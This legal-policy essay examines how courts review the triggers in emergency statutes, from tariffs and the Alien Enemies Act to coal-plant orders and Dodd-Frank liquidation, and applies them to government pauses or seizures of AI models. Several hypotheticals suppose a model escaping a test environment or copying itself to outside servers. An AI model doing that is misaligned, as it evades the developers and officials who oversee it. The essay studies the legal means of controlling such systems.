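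In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), the Supreme Court treated an emergency as a fact that judges could examine, even though Congress had declared that it continued. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that on the facts the justices knew that day, they would have to say the rent law "has ceased to operate". But the rent order in the case dated from 1922, so the Court sent the case back for evidence about conditions at that time.

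A company challenging a presidential emergency could cite *Chastleton*, but the case is only loosely comparable because the Court was deciding whether an act of Congress was still constitutional, not whether a president had met a condition in a statute. The justices could also easily judge whether apartments were scarce, since they worked in the city and didn't need secret intelligence.

The Court has usually deferred more when a president judged the danger. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a New York militiaman had ignored a call to serve in the War of 1812. A statute let the President call out the militia when the country was in "imminent danger of invasion", and the Court held that the President alone decided whether that danger existed. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), three years after the fighting stopped, the Court refused by five votes to four to rule that the war with Germany had ended.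 Both cases would help the government defend an order under section 4882, which applies when war is under way or "imminent".

Courts have been just as reluctant to review declared emergencies. In 1975 a federal appeals court reviewing an import surcharge that President Nixon had imposed during an emergency said judges would not normally ask whether he was right to declare the emergency or keep it in force. The National Emergencies Act, passed the next year, gave courts little more basis for review. But the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) notes that the statutes a declaration activates often have limits of their own. Challengers therefore tend to contest the president's use of those statutes rather than the declaration itself.

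### The tariff case

In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once a president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the Act lets him "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Learning Resources, a toy company, and other importers sued.

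On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the President in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). The Court held that the words "regulate . . . importation" do not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

That ruling concerned what the power allows a president to do. The justices did not decide whether a trade deficit that had lasted for decades was an unusual threat, or whether courts may review that question. The government had argued that courts may not, and a future president can make the same argument.

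A lower court had come closer to ruling on the trigger. The Act allows its powers to be used only to "deal with" the declared threat, and in May 2025 the Court of International Trade held that the drug-trafficking tariffs failed this condition. It reasoned that the tariffs put pressure on foreign governments but did nothing directly about the smuggling. The Supreme Court did not need to settle the question because it ruled that the Act does not authorize tariffs at all.

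The decision helps an AI developer if a president tries to stretch the Act's powers, for example by reading a power over foreign transactions as a power to stop a model from serving Americans. It helps much less with an argument that the threat began in the United States. That argument relies on the foreign-source requirement, which is the developer's best protection under this Act, and the Supreme Court has not said whether judges will enforce it.

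### "Invasion" and the Alien Enemies Act

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the President detain and remove a hostile nation's citizens without the usual immigration process. It applies during a declared war, or when a "foreign nation or government" carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". The President must also proclaim the event publicly.

On March 14, 2025, Trump issued such a proclamation against Venezuelans who belonged to the gang Tren de Aragua. As Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, Trump claimed that the gang was waging "irregular warfare" inside the United States, using drugs as a weapon and acting partly at the direction of Venezuela's government. Vladeck writes in *The End of the Alien Enemies* that the administration's own intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis for the proclamation.

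A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against the government on September 2, 2025. Kudrin and Thomas (2025), in *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*, reported that the panel found that none of the Alien Enemies Act's conditions were met, even if the government's facts were accepted. The panel therefore had to decide only what an invasion is, not whether the President was wrong about Tren de Aragua. The majority thought an invasion or incursion required at least some military action.

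The challengers also had a textual argument. The Constitutional Accountability Center points out that the Act requires a foreign nation or government, and that even if the gang had acted for Venezuela, the President could have invoked the Act only against Venezuela. A president who blamed an escaped model on "foreign actors" in general would have great trouble meeting this requirement, which is the strictest form of foreign nexus.

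On September 30, four weeks after the panel ruled, the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which vacated the panel's decision. One judge complained in the rehearing order, *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2025), that courts were telling the executive it could not treat illegal entries as an invasion. When the full court heard argument in January, some judges favored broad deference to the President and others doubted that their role was so limited, according to Eakin (2026), in *5th Circ. Appears Divided On President's Alien Enemies Power*.

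The court never had to decide the question, because the government removed all three named Venezuelans under ordinary immigration law. On August 13, 2026, the court dismissed the appeal because it could no longer do anything for them. Judge James Ho wrote separately that he would have upheld the proclamation, because he believes judges should defer when a president declares an invasion.

Vladeck thinks the government deliberately let the case end because it expected to lose. He adds that, as far as the public record shows, the government has removed nobody under the Act since March 15, 2025, so the litigation worked for the people it was meant to protect. But no binding decision on the word "invasion" survives, and a later president could try the same theory.

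A short AI order could escape review the same way. The Commerce Department began easing its restrictions on Anthropic's models after two weeks, long before any appeals court could have ruled. Officials who expect to lose can lift an order once it has served its purpose and then ask the judge to dismiss the case.

### The National Guard cases

Section 12406 of title 10 lets the President call a state's National Guard into federal service when there is an invasion by a foreign nation, a rebellion, or the danger of either, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Trump used it in 2025 to send troops to Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, saying that protesters were attacking immigration officers and obstructing their work.

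California sued first. The government relied on *Martin v. Mott* and argued that no court could review the President's decision. On June 19, 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states disagreed, but it adopted a lenient test from a 1932 case about a Texas governor who had used troops to limit oil production. Under that test, the President's view only had to fall within a "range of honest judgment". The judges thought it probably did, because protesters in Los Angeles had recently thrown objects at officers and damaged federal property.

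The same test produced a different result in Portland. On October 4 Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, found that the protests there had been small and mostly calm in the weeks before the order. She called Trump's assessment "simply untethered to the facts". A divided appeals panel suspended her ruling, but the full appeals court set the panel's decision aside. In November, after a trial, she permanently barred the deployment.

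In the Chicago case, the Supreme Court relied on the statute's wording when it refused, on December 23, to let the deployment proceed. Three justices dissented. The majority thought "regular forces" probably meant the active-duty military, not civilian federal officers. The President would therefore have to show that he could not enforce the law even with the military. He would also have to show that the military could legally enforce the law in Illinois, and the government had not identified any law that allowed this.

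The decision was only interim, but on December 31 Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities. The justices did not need to decide how violent Chicago was. Judge Immergut had rejected a president's account of the facts, which is much rarer, and she could do so because local police had kept daily records of the protests. Few outsiders would have comparable records of an AI model's behavior.

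### The Campbell coal plant

Of these statutes, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the closest to an AI shutdown law, because it lets a federal official direct how a private company runs its machines. The Secretary of Energy may use it during a war, or after determining that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in electricity demand, a shortage of power, fuel or facilities, "or other causes".

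Energy secretaries traditionally used this power for storms and heat waves. For example, when a winter storm hit in January 2026, the department issued 20 such orders, none for more than 20 days, according to the R Street Institute's *The DOE’s Generator Retirement Policy Needs Guardrails*.

On May 23, 2025, the Department of Energy used its emergency power to keep the aging J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open. Consumers Energy was about to retire the plant after years of planning that state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved. The department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) quotes its finding that an emergency existed in parts of the Midwest "due to a shortage of electric energy, a shortage of facilities", and other causes.

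Michigan challenged the order in court in July 2025 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Attorney General Nessel Files Appeal Challenging DOE Order Mandating Continued Operation*, 2025). Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations also sued. Rives (2026) reported that when the judges heard the case the following May, the government argued that the Secretary alone could decide how much risk was too much.

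The D.C. Circuit rejected that reading on September 11 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). All three judges agreed, according to Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026), *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*. The court held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and that the risk must require immediate action by the department itself rather than by the states. Concern about supply some years ahead was not enough. The court warned that the department's view of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions", as quoted in Howland (2026), *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*.

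An AI company could use only part of this reasoning. The court based its demand for immediacy on the ordinary meaning of "emergency", so a company could argue that a capability that might become dangerous next year is not an emergency either. But the court also relied heavily on states having regulated power plants for almost a century. States have no comparable history with AI models, so a judge would have less reason to treat a federal order as a last resort.

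The ruling has not closed the plant. In late October, the department asked the full court to rehear the case (Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case*, 2026). A coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the panel had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The request still appears to be pending.

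On November 13 the Energy Department issued its seventh order to keep the Campbell coal plant running. The order lasts through February 12, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026).

Consumers Energy did not challenge the order. It joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs from electricity customers, and those costs have passed $300 million, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. A company that can pass its costs on to customers has little reason to dispute whether the statutory trigger was met, and without the states and environmental groups, a court might never have ruled. An AI developer ordered to stop serving its customers could not recover its losses from them, so it would have a stronger reason to sue.

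### Which words courts examine

In most of these cases, the judges accepted or avoided the government's facts and decided what a word in the statute meant. Judges interpret statutes routinely, but they are far less comfortable contradicting a president about how dangerous something is. In 2024 the Supreme Court told them to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable one. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, connects the coal-plant orders to that change and to changes in how the Court reviews emergency powers.

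Some statutes also give the official's opinion legal weight. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA employee challenged his dismissal under a law that let the CIA director dismiss staff whenever he "shall deem" it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The Supreme Court held that these words gave judges no standard to apply, although the employee could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. The priority power in the Defense Production Act has almost the same wording, because it depends on what the President deems necessary or appropriate.

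| Wording | How courts treated it | Nearest wording for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulate . . . importation" | Supreme Court interpreted it; government lost | "Export" in the export-control rules |
| "Regular forces" | Supreme Court interpreted it provisionally; government lost | "Articles or materials" in section 3816 |
| "Emergency", tied to electricity shortages | Appeals court interpreted it; government lost and wants a rehearing | "Imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act |
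| "Invasion or predatory incursion" | Panel interpreted it; full court erased the ruling | "War" in section 4882 |
| "Unusual and extraordinary threat" | Supreme Court left it undecided | The same words, in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| "Deem . . . necessary or advisable" | Supreme Court left it to the official | "Necessary or appropriate" in the Defense Production Act |

Courts enforce triggers that name concrete events more readily than phrases like "national security", but not consistently. "Invasion" sounds like a concrete event, yet the New Orleans judges disagreed about whether to question the President's use of the word. The D.C. Circuit enforced the vaguer term "emergency" because the statute listed the kinds of shortage that count and placed the power alongside milder ones that states could use first. The National Emergencies Act has no such language to narrow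 the word.

If Congress let the government stop a model in an "AI emergency" without defining the term, a court might leave the whole question to the President. If the law instead listed the failures that qualify and required that the danger call for action within days, a judge would have limits to enforce. The AI Kill Switch Act lists qualifying failures. A company could, for example, ask a court to decide whether an escape from a test environment still counts as "structured testing", and the court would not have to judge how dangerous the model was.

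The refusal trigger in section 3816 would probably do well too, except on the points that the statute leaves to the President.

### Statutes that limit review

Congress can make a trigger harder to enforce by restricting access to the courts. The foreign investment law bars judicial review of the President's decision to block a transaction and of the findings behind it, although companies can still challenge the procedure on some constitutional grounds. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency.

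A company that received an export-control letter would therefore have to argue that the department had exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable. A court could still decide whether using a model counts as exporting it, because that is a question of authority. But it might never consider whether the risk was "unacceptable", even if the department's evidence was poor.

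The AI Kill Switch Act does not specifically bar courts from reviewing the facts. Challenges would go to the D.C. Circuit, where one panel ruled against the Energy Department on September 11 and another upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic two weeks later. A company's chances may depend a good deal on which three judges hear its case.

### Months in court, hours to comply

A company can have the better reading of a statute and still lose the time that matters. These are the dates in four of the disputes:

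| Dispute | Government acted | First court ruling against it | Latest decision | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs over trade deficits | April 2, 2025 | May 28, 2025, then suspended | February 20, 2026 | Importers kept paying |
| Alien Enemies Act | March 14, 2025 | March 15, 2025 | August 13, 2026, with no ruling on "invasion" | Removals on the first day, apparently none since |
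| National Guard in Chicago | October 4, 2025 | October 9, 2025 | December 23, 2025 | Courts kept the troops off the streets |
| Campbell coal plant | May 23, 2025 | September 11, 2026 | September 11, 2026 | The plant kept running |

The fastest of these cases took eleven weeks to reach a decision from the highest court involved, and the coal plant case took almost sixteen months. The steel companies got a faster ruling in 1952, when the Supreme Court decided their case eight weeks after Truman's order. Even eight weeks would be slow for a developer told to shut down a model by the evening.

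Judges can act much faster when they only have to keep things as they are. In April 2025, lawyers for Venezuelans held in Texas learned that the government seemed about to remove them. According to Elrod, the lawyers asked a trial judge for an emergency order at 12:34 a.m. on April 18, and the Supreme Court told the government at 11:52 p.m. that day not to remove anyone in the group. The case went through the trial court, the appeals court and the Supreme Court in a little over 23 hours.

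A fast ruling did not help the first group of Venezuelans. The White House made its proclamation public on Saturday, March 15, when the removals were already under way. A judge in Washington ordered a halt that day, but Vladeck recounts that the government did not turn back planes already in the air. If officials can finish an irreversible step within hours, a court order may come too late even when a judge acts immediately.

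An AI developer would also find it harder than the Venezuelans did to get a quick court order pausing the government's action. The justices could be fairly sure that holding people in Texas for a few more weeks endangered nobody. A judge asked to suspend a shutdown order would have to consider that the government might be right and that the model might spread while the lawyers argued. The judge would also be working from evidence that was technical, partly secret and a few hours old. Most judges would probably leave the order in place.

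So in practice the company would comply and sue afterwards, as the steel companies did. Anthropic shut off both models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter, before any court could have held a useful hearing.

Courts can undo an unlawful shutdown order more fully than an unlawful seizure. If a court finds after three months that a shutdown order was unlawful, the company can switch the model back on, having lost revenue and perhaps customers but not its property. If agents have occupied the data center and copied the model weights, the court can return the building and order the government to delete its copies, but it will have trouble checking that every copy is gone. A trigger for seizure therefore has to restrain the government mainly before anyone sues, so it must be clear enough that government lawyers advise against a seizure when it hasn't been met.

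Officials can also renew an order faster than courts can review it. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling concerned the first Campbell order, which had expired in August 2025, and the department issued another after it lost. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Commerce Secretary renew its 90-day orders. A company could bring only constitutional claims against a provisional order, so no judge would consider whether the risk was "imminent" until the Secretary had made the order final.

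## Who should decide, and how the power should end

Courts often rule only after a government order has achieved its purpose, so the statute itself has to provide much of the restraint on a president. Congress can require several officials to agree before the government acts, and it can set a date on which the power ends. Supporters of loose triggers for AI think these controls would make such triggers safe. Skeptics reply that one president appoints most of the officials involved, and that a deadline achieves little once the government has copied a company's model weights. Banking law offers the best evidence on both claims, because Congress has already attached these controls to a peacetime power to take over private companies.

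### Orderly liquidation of a financial company

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act created the orderly liquidation authority. It lets the Treasury Secretary hand a failing financial company to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits, which then runs the company and winds it up. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section, a company is "in danger of default" if, for example, it is likely to suffer losses that would use up its capital and has no reasonable prospect of avoiding them. Officials can therefore act before the company has missed a payment, even if it looks healthy from outside.

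A takeover goes through these steps:

1. The FDIC's board and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors each vote on a written recommendation, which needs two-thirds of the members then serving on each. It must explain, among other things, why ordinary bankruptcy would not be appropriate. Other officials take part if the company is mainly a broker or an insurer.
2. The Treasury Secretary consults the President and makes seven findings. They include that the company is in default or in danger of it, that its failure would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.
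3. The Secretary notifies the company. If its directors consent, the FDIC takes over.
4. If the directors object, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington, and the company may oppose it at a confidential hearing.
5. The judge has 24 hours to rule. After that, the petition succeeds automatically.
6. Within 24 hours of the takeover, the Secretary explains the decision to congressional leaders of both parties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews it later.

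According to Dodd Frank Update, regulators often call this the "three keys process" because the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Treasury must normally all agree.

By law, the President has no vote and cannot order a takeover that the two boards refuse to recommend. In practice, his influence depends on whether he can dismiss the people who disagree with him. He can replace a Treasury Secretary, so most of the restraint has to come from the boards. Vacancies weaken that restraint, since two votes would be enough on a board with only three serving members.

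The court's role is limited. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review* section, the judge may review only two of the seven findings: that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that it is a financial company. The judge decides only whether those findings were "arbitrary and capricious", a lenient test that an official can usually pass by giving a reasoned explanation. The company could not argue at the hearing that the financial system would survive its failure. If the judge rejects the petition, the Secretary may correct it and refile immediately. An appeal does not delay the takeover, so a company might win its appeal after most of the business was gone.

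Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition can go to prison for up to five years, presumably because the news could start a run on the company. An AI statute might need similar secrecy to avoid publicizing a model's dangerous ability, but users would notice within minutes if a popular model stopped working.

The authority does not cover AI developers because, under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section, a nonbank company generally qualifies only if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from financial activities. Congress could write a similar law for AI, but two parts of the existing one would work poorly there.

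The first is the test for danger. Officials can compare a financial company's assets with its debts, but they have no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping.

An FDIC takeover must end after three years, with up to two one-year extensions and further time only to finish lawsuits. By then the FDIC will normally have sold or broken up the company, and the Act requires it to remove the managers responsible for the failure. A developer whose model had escaped might still be solvent and valuable, so an AI statute would also need a way to give the business back.

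### The record in banking

The government appears never to have used the orderly liquidation authority. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) found that officials did not use it when three large regional banks failed in 2023. The law excludes insured banks, and two of the three had no parent company. FDIC officials told GAO that the authority could have covered Silicon Valley Bank's parent if the parent's bankruptcy had seriously threatened financial stability.

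This record could mean that the votes restrain officials, or only that few crises since 2010 have called for the power. Staying ready to use it has been hard. In 2023 the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had not kept a consistent focus on preparing, and made 17 recommendations. By March 2025 the FDIC had fully carried out seven of them. An agency that might have to take over an AI developer once in twenty years would likewise struggle to keep skilled staff.

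Officials have used a related power more often. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the cheapest way to deal with it. It can spend more under the "systemic risk exception", which requires the same two-thirds votes of both boards and a decision by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) counts six uses, five of them during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

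The sixth shows that several officials can agree quickly. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, and the Secretary approved the exception that Sunday. Two days may still be too slow if an AI model has escaped.

The earlier uses showed less restraint. None of the first five involved a bank that the FDIC had taken over, although Congress clearly meant the exception for such banks. Officials used it to justify two programs open to all banks, including healthy ones. The required votes did not prevent this, probably because everyone voting was frightened by the same crisis and wanted the same result. Congress narrowed the exception in 2010, after the emergency had passed.

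The Congressional Research Service warns that officials with broad discretion may have "itchy trigger fingers", but that narrowing their discretion further could slow their response to the next crisis. It also notes that the Federal Reserve responded aggressively to COVID-19 even after the Dodd-Frank Act put more conditions on its emergency lending. Some conditions evidently add little delay, especially if officials can prepare the paperwork in advance.

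### Nuclear plants and the role of Congress

Under Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act (*Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* in the U.S. Code), Congress must first declare a war or an emergency. A declaration by the President alone is not enough. Once Congress has acted, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may enter a plant and operate it, with compensation to the owner.

This is a much stronger restraint than the banking votes, because the President does not appoint members of Congress. It is also much slower, and Section 108 sets no deadline for a vote and has no provision for a crisis that begins while Congress is away.

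But two other sections of the same Act let the Commission act without a declaration from Congress. Under Section 186, which covers revoking a licence, the Commission may enter and operate a plant before the usual hearings if it finds that the case is of extreme importance to national security or public health and safety. Section 188 lets it take possession of a plant whose licence it has revoked and keep the plant running if the public needs it.

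The Commission can revoke an owner's licence for lying to it or breaking the licence's terms, while section 108 applies even to owners who have done nothing wrong. Congress seems to have let the agency act against operators who failed to meet its standards, but kept the decision for itself when the government's reason had nothing to do with the operator. An AI law could divide the decisions the same way, but Congress would first have to create a general federal licence for American developers, who currently hold none that an agency could revoke.

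### Emergencies that lapse without a vote

Several bills would let the President declare an emergency alone but require Congress to approve it within weeks. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, described an early version as reversing the current rule, under which an emergency continues unless Congress can override a veto.

Representatives Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the latest version, the ARTICLE ONE Act, on August 20, 2026 (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). The bill would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it (U.S. House of Representatives, *ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). Congress could approve some of the powers the President named and strike out others. Each yearly renewal would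 need a new resolution.

A committee would have ten days to consider the resolution before losing control of it, and the Senate could debate it for at most ten hours once it reached the floor. These limits would prevent a minority from blocking the resolution by talking, though a majority of either house could still end an emergency by refusing to approve it.

Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act*, written about an earlier version of this design, argues that the design keeps the President's flexibility where it matters most, immediately after a crisis begins. That is true, but the same flexibility is a weakness for AI, because thirty days is long enough to copy a company's weights, question its engineers and close its main product. As under present law, ending the emergency would not undo any of this.

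It could also end a justified order by accident. Suppose officials contain an escaped model by the twentieth day, Congress thinks the danger is over and never votes, and copies reappear on the fortieth day. The bill would bar the President from declaring another emergency over "the same circumstances" for the rest of his term. Government lawyers would argue that the new copies were new circumstances, but the model would be spreading during the dispute.

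Party loyalty is another problem with requiring Congress to approve an emergency. Members of the President's party might approve any emergency he declared, and an opposition majority might reject a justified one. The requirement would restrain a president least when his party controlled both houses.

The bill's 30-day rule would not apply to emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and this exemption may matter more to AI companies than any of this. Cohen complained that an emergency from the Carter administration is still in effect, but the bill would probably not affect it, because that emergency supports sanctions on Iran. A president who used the same Act against an AI company's foreign customers would not need Congress's approval either. The rule would have more effect if Congress also passed H.R. 7688, which would make part of the Defense Production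 Act depend on a declared emergency. Federal control over who could buy advanced chips would then probably end after 30 days unless Congress approved the emergency.

None of the current bills appears to have reached a floor vote, and all of them will expire in January. Cohen introduced a similar bill, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), in June 2025. The *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), from Arizona Republican Andy Biggs, also has a 30-day limit and has not advanced since January 2025. That month Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, offered his REPUBLIC Act as an amendment to an immigration bill (Congressional Record, 2025). A Senate committee had passed it in the previous Congress, according to *HSGAC Passes Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan REPUBLIC Act* (Office of Sen. Rand Paul).

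In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to begin limiting emergency powers. He and the legal scholar Joshua Braver want closer review by judges as well as short deadlines and congressional approval, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Closer review could help in the first 30 days, which the bills leave to the President. But for these limits to become law, a president would have to sign a bill reducing his own power, or Congress would have to override his veto.

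### An illustration: a law with three stages

A single trigger has to suit both a two-day pause and the occupation of a data center. Congress could instead require more agreement for government actions that are harder to undo. The table sketches such a law. No one has introduced it as a bill, and the time limits are only examples.

| | Pause | Longer order | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Secretary, two-thirds of an expert board, and a federal judge | Congress, by joint resolution |
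| What they must find | A credible risk of a failure listed in the law | A listed failure has happened, or probably will within weeks | The company cannot or will not contain the model |
| What the government may do | Stop the model and preserve its records | Also inspect, restrict training and direct cloud providers | Take possession of named facilities and weights |
| Time limit | 7 days, or 10 if a judge is considering a longer order; no repeat on the same facts | 60 days; renewal needs all three approvals again | 90 days, unless Congress votes again |
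| Time needed to start | Hours | Several days | A day if the danger is obvious; otherwise perhaps two weeks |

Financial laws in the U.S. Code already contain some of these parts. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can issue a temporary order that takes effect on delivery, and the company has ten days to ask a court to suspend it. The 2008 bank rescue law requires judges to decide requests for a temporary restraining order within three days. The section *Mitigation of Risks to Financial Stability* lets the Federal Reserve restrict a large financial company that gravely threatens the financial system, but only if two-thirds of a council of regulators agree. The Federal Reserve can force the company to sell assets only if milder measures would not be enough.

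**The pause** is the fastest measure. If a developer reported on Monday morning that its model had copied itself to an outside server, the Secretary could stop the model that afternoon. The check on this power is weak, because one official, whom the President can fire at will, makes the finding. A developer that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose nearly $10 million in a week, so even the threat of a pause would give officials leverage. The ban on repeats limits that leverage, because a Secretary could otherwise order one pause after another, much as the Energy Department has renewed its orders to the Campbell coal plant.

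**The longer order** would include a check on the facts. By Friday the board would have seen the developer's records, and the judge could hear from both sides while the pause kept the model off. The order would therefore not need the Dodd-Frank Act's automatic approval, and it would end if the judge did not rule in time. That would protect the company but could also release a dangerous model. The board would help only if the President could not easily dismiss its members and if they understood the technology, and the government would have to compete with developers for people with that knowledge.

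**Seizure** is the power that a required vote in Congress would restrain the most, but also slow the most. Members would have to defend their votes publicly, and a president could not take a company's model weights merely because he wanted them. The vote could be slow because members would need a classified briefing on a danger that few of them understood, and either house could ignore a deadline for voting. A resolution that named one company might also be challenged as punishment without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Its drafters would have to show that they were containing a danger and that the government would pay for the property.

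The gap between the first and last stages is the hardest part of the design. A company might defy the pause, or try to obey and fail, a week before Congress could vote. The law could let a judge authorize federal marshals to enter the data center and cut the power, but not to operate the machines or copy anything. That would be closer to a search warrant than to taking over a business, and a judge can approve a warrant overnight. Cutting the power would not stop copies of the AI on servers abroad. It could also cut off hospitals or other customers that shared the same machines, so the marshals would need engineers who knew which ones to switch off.
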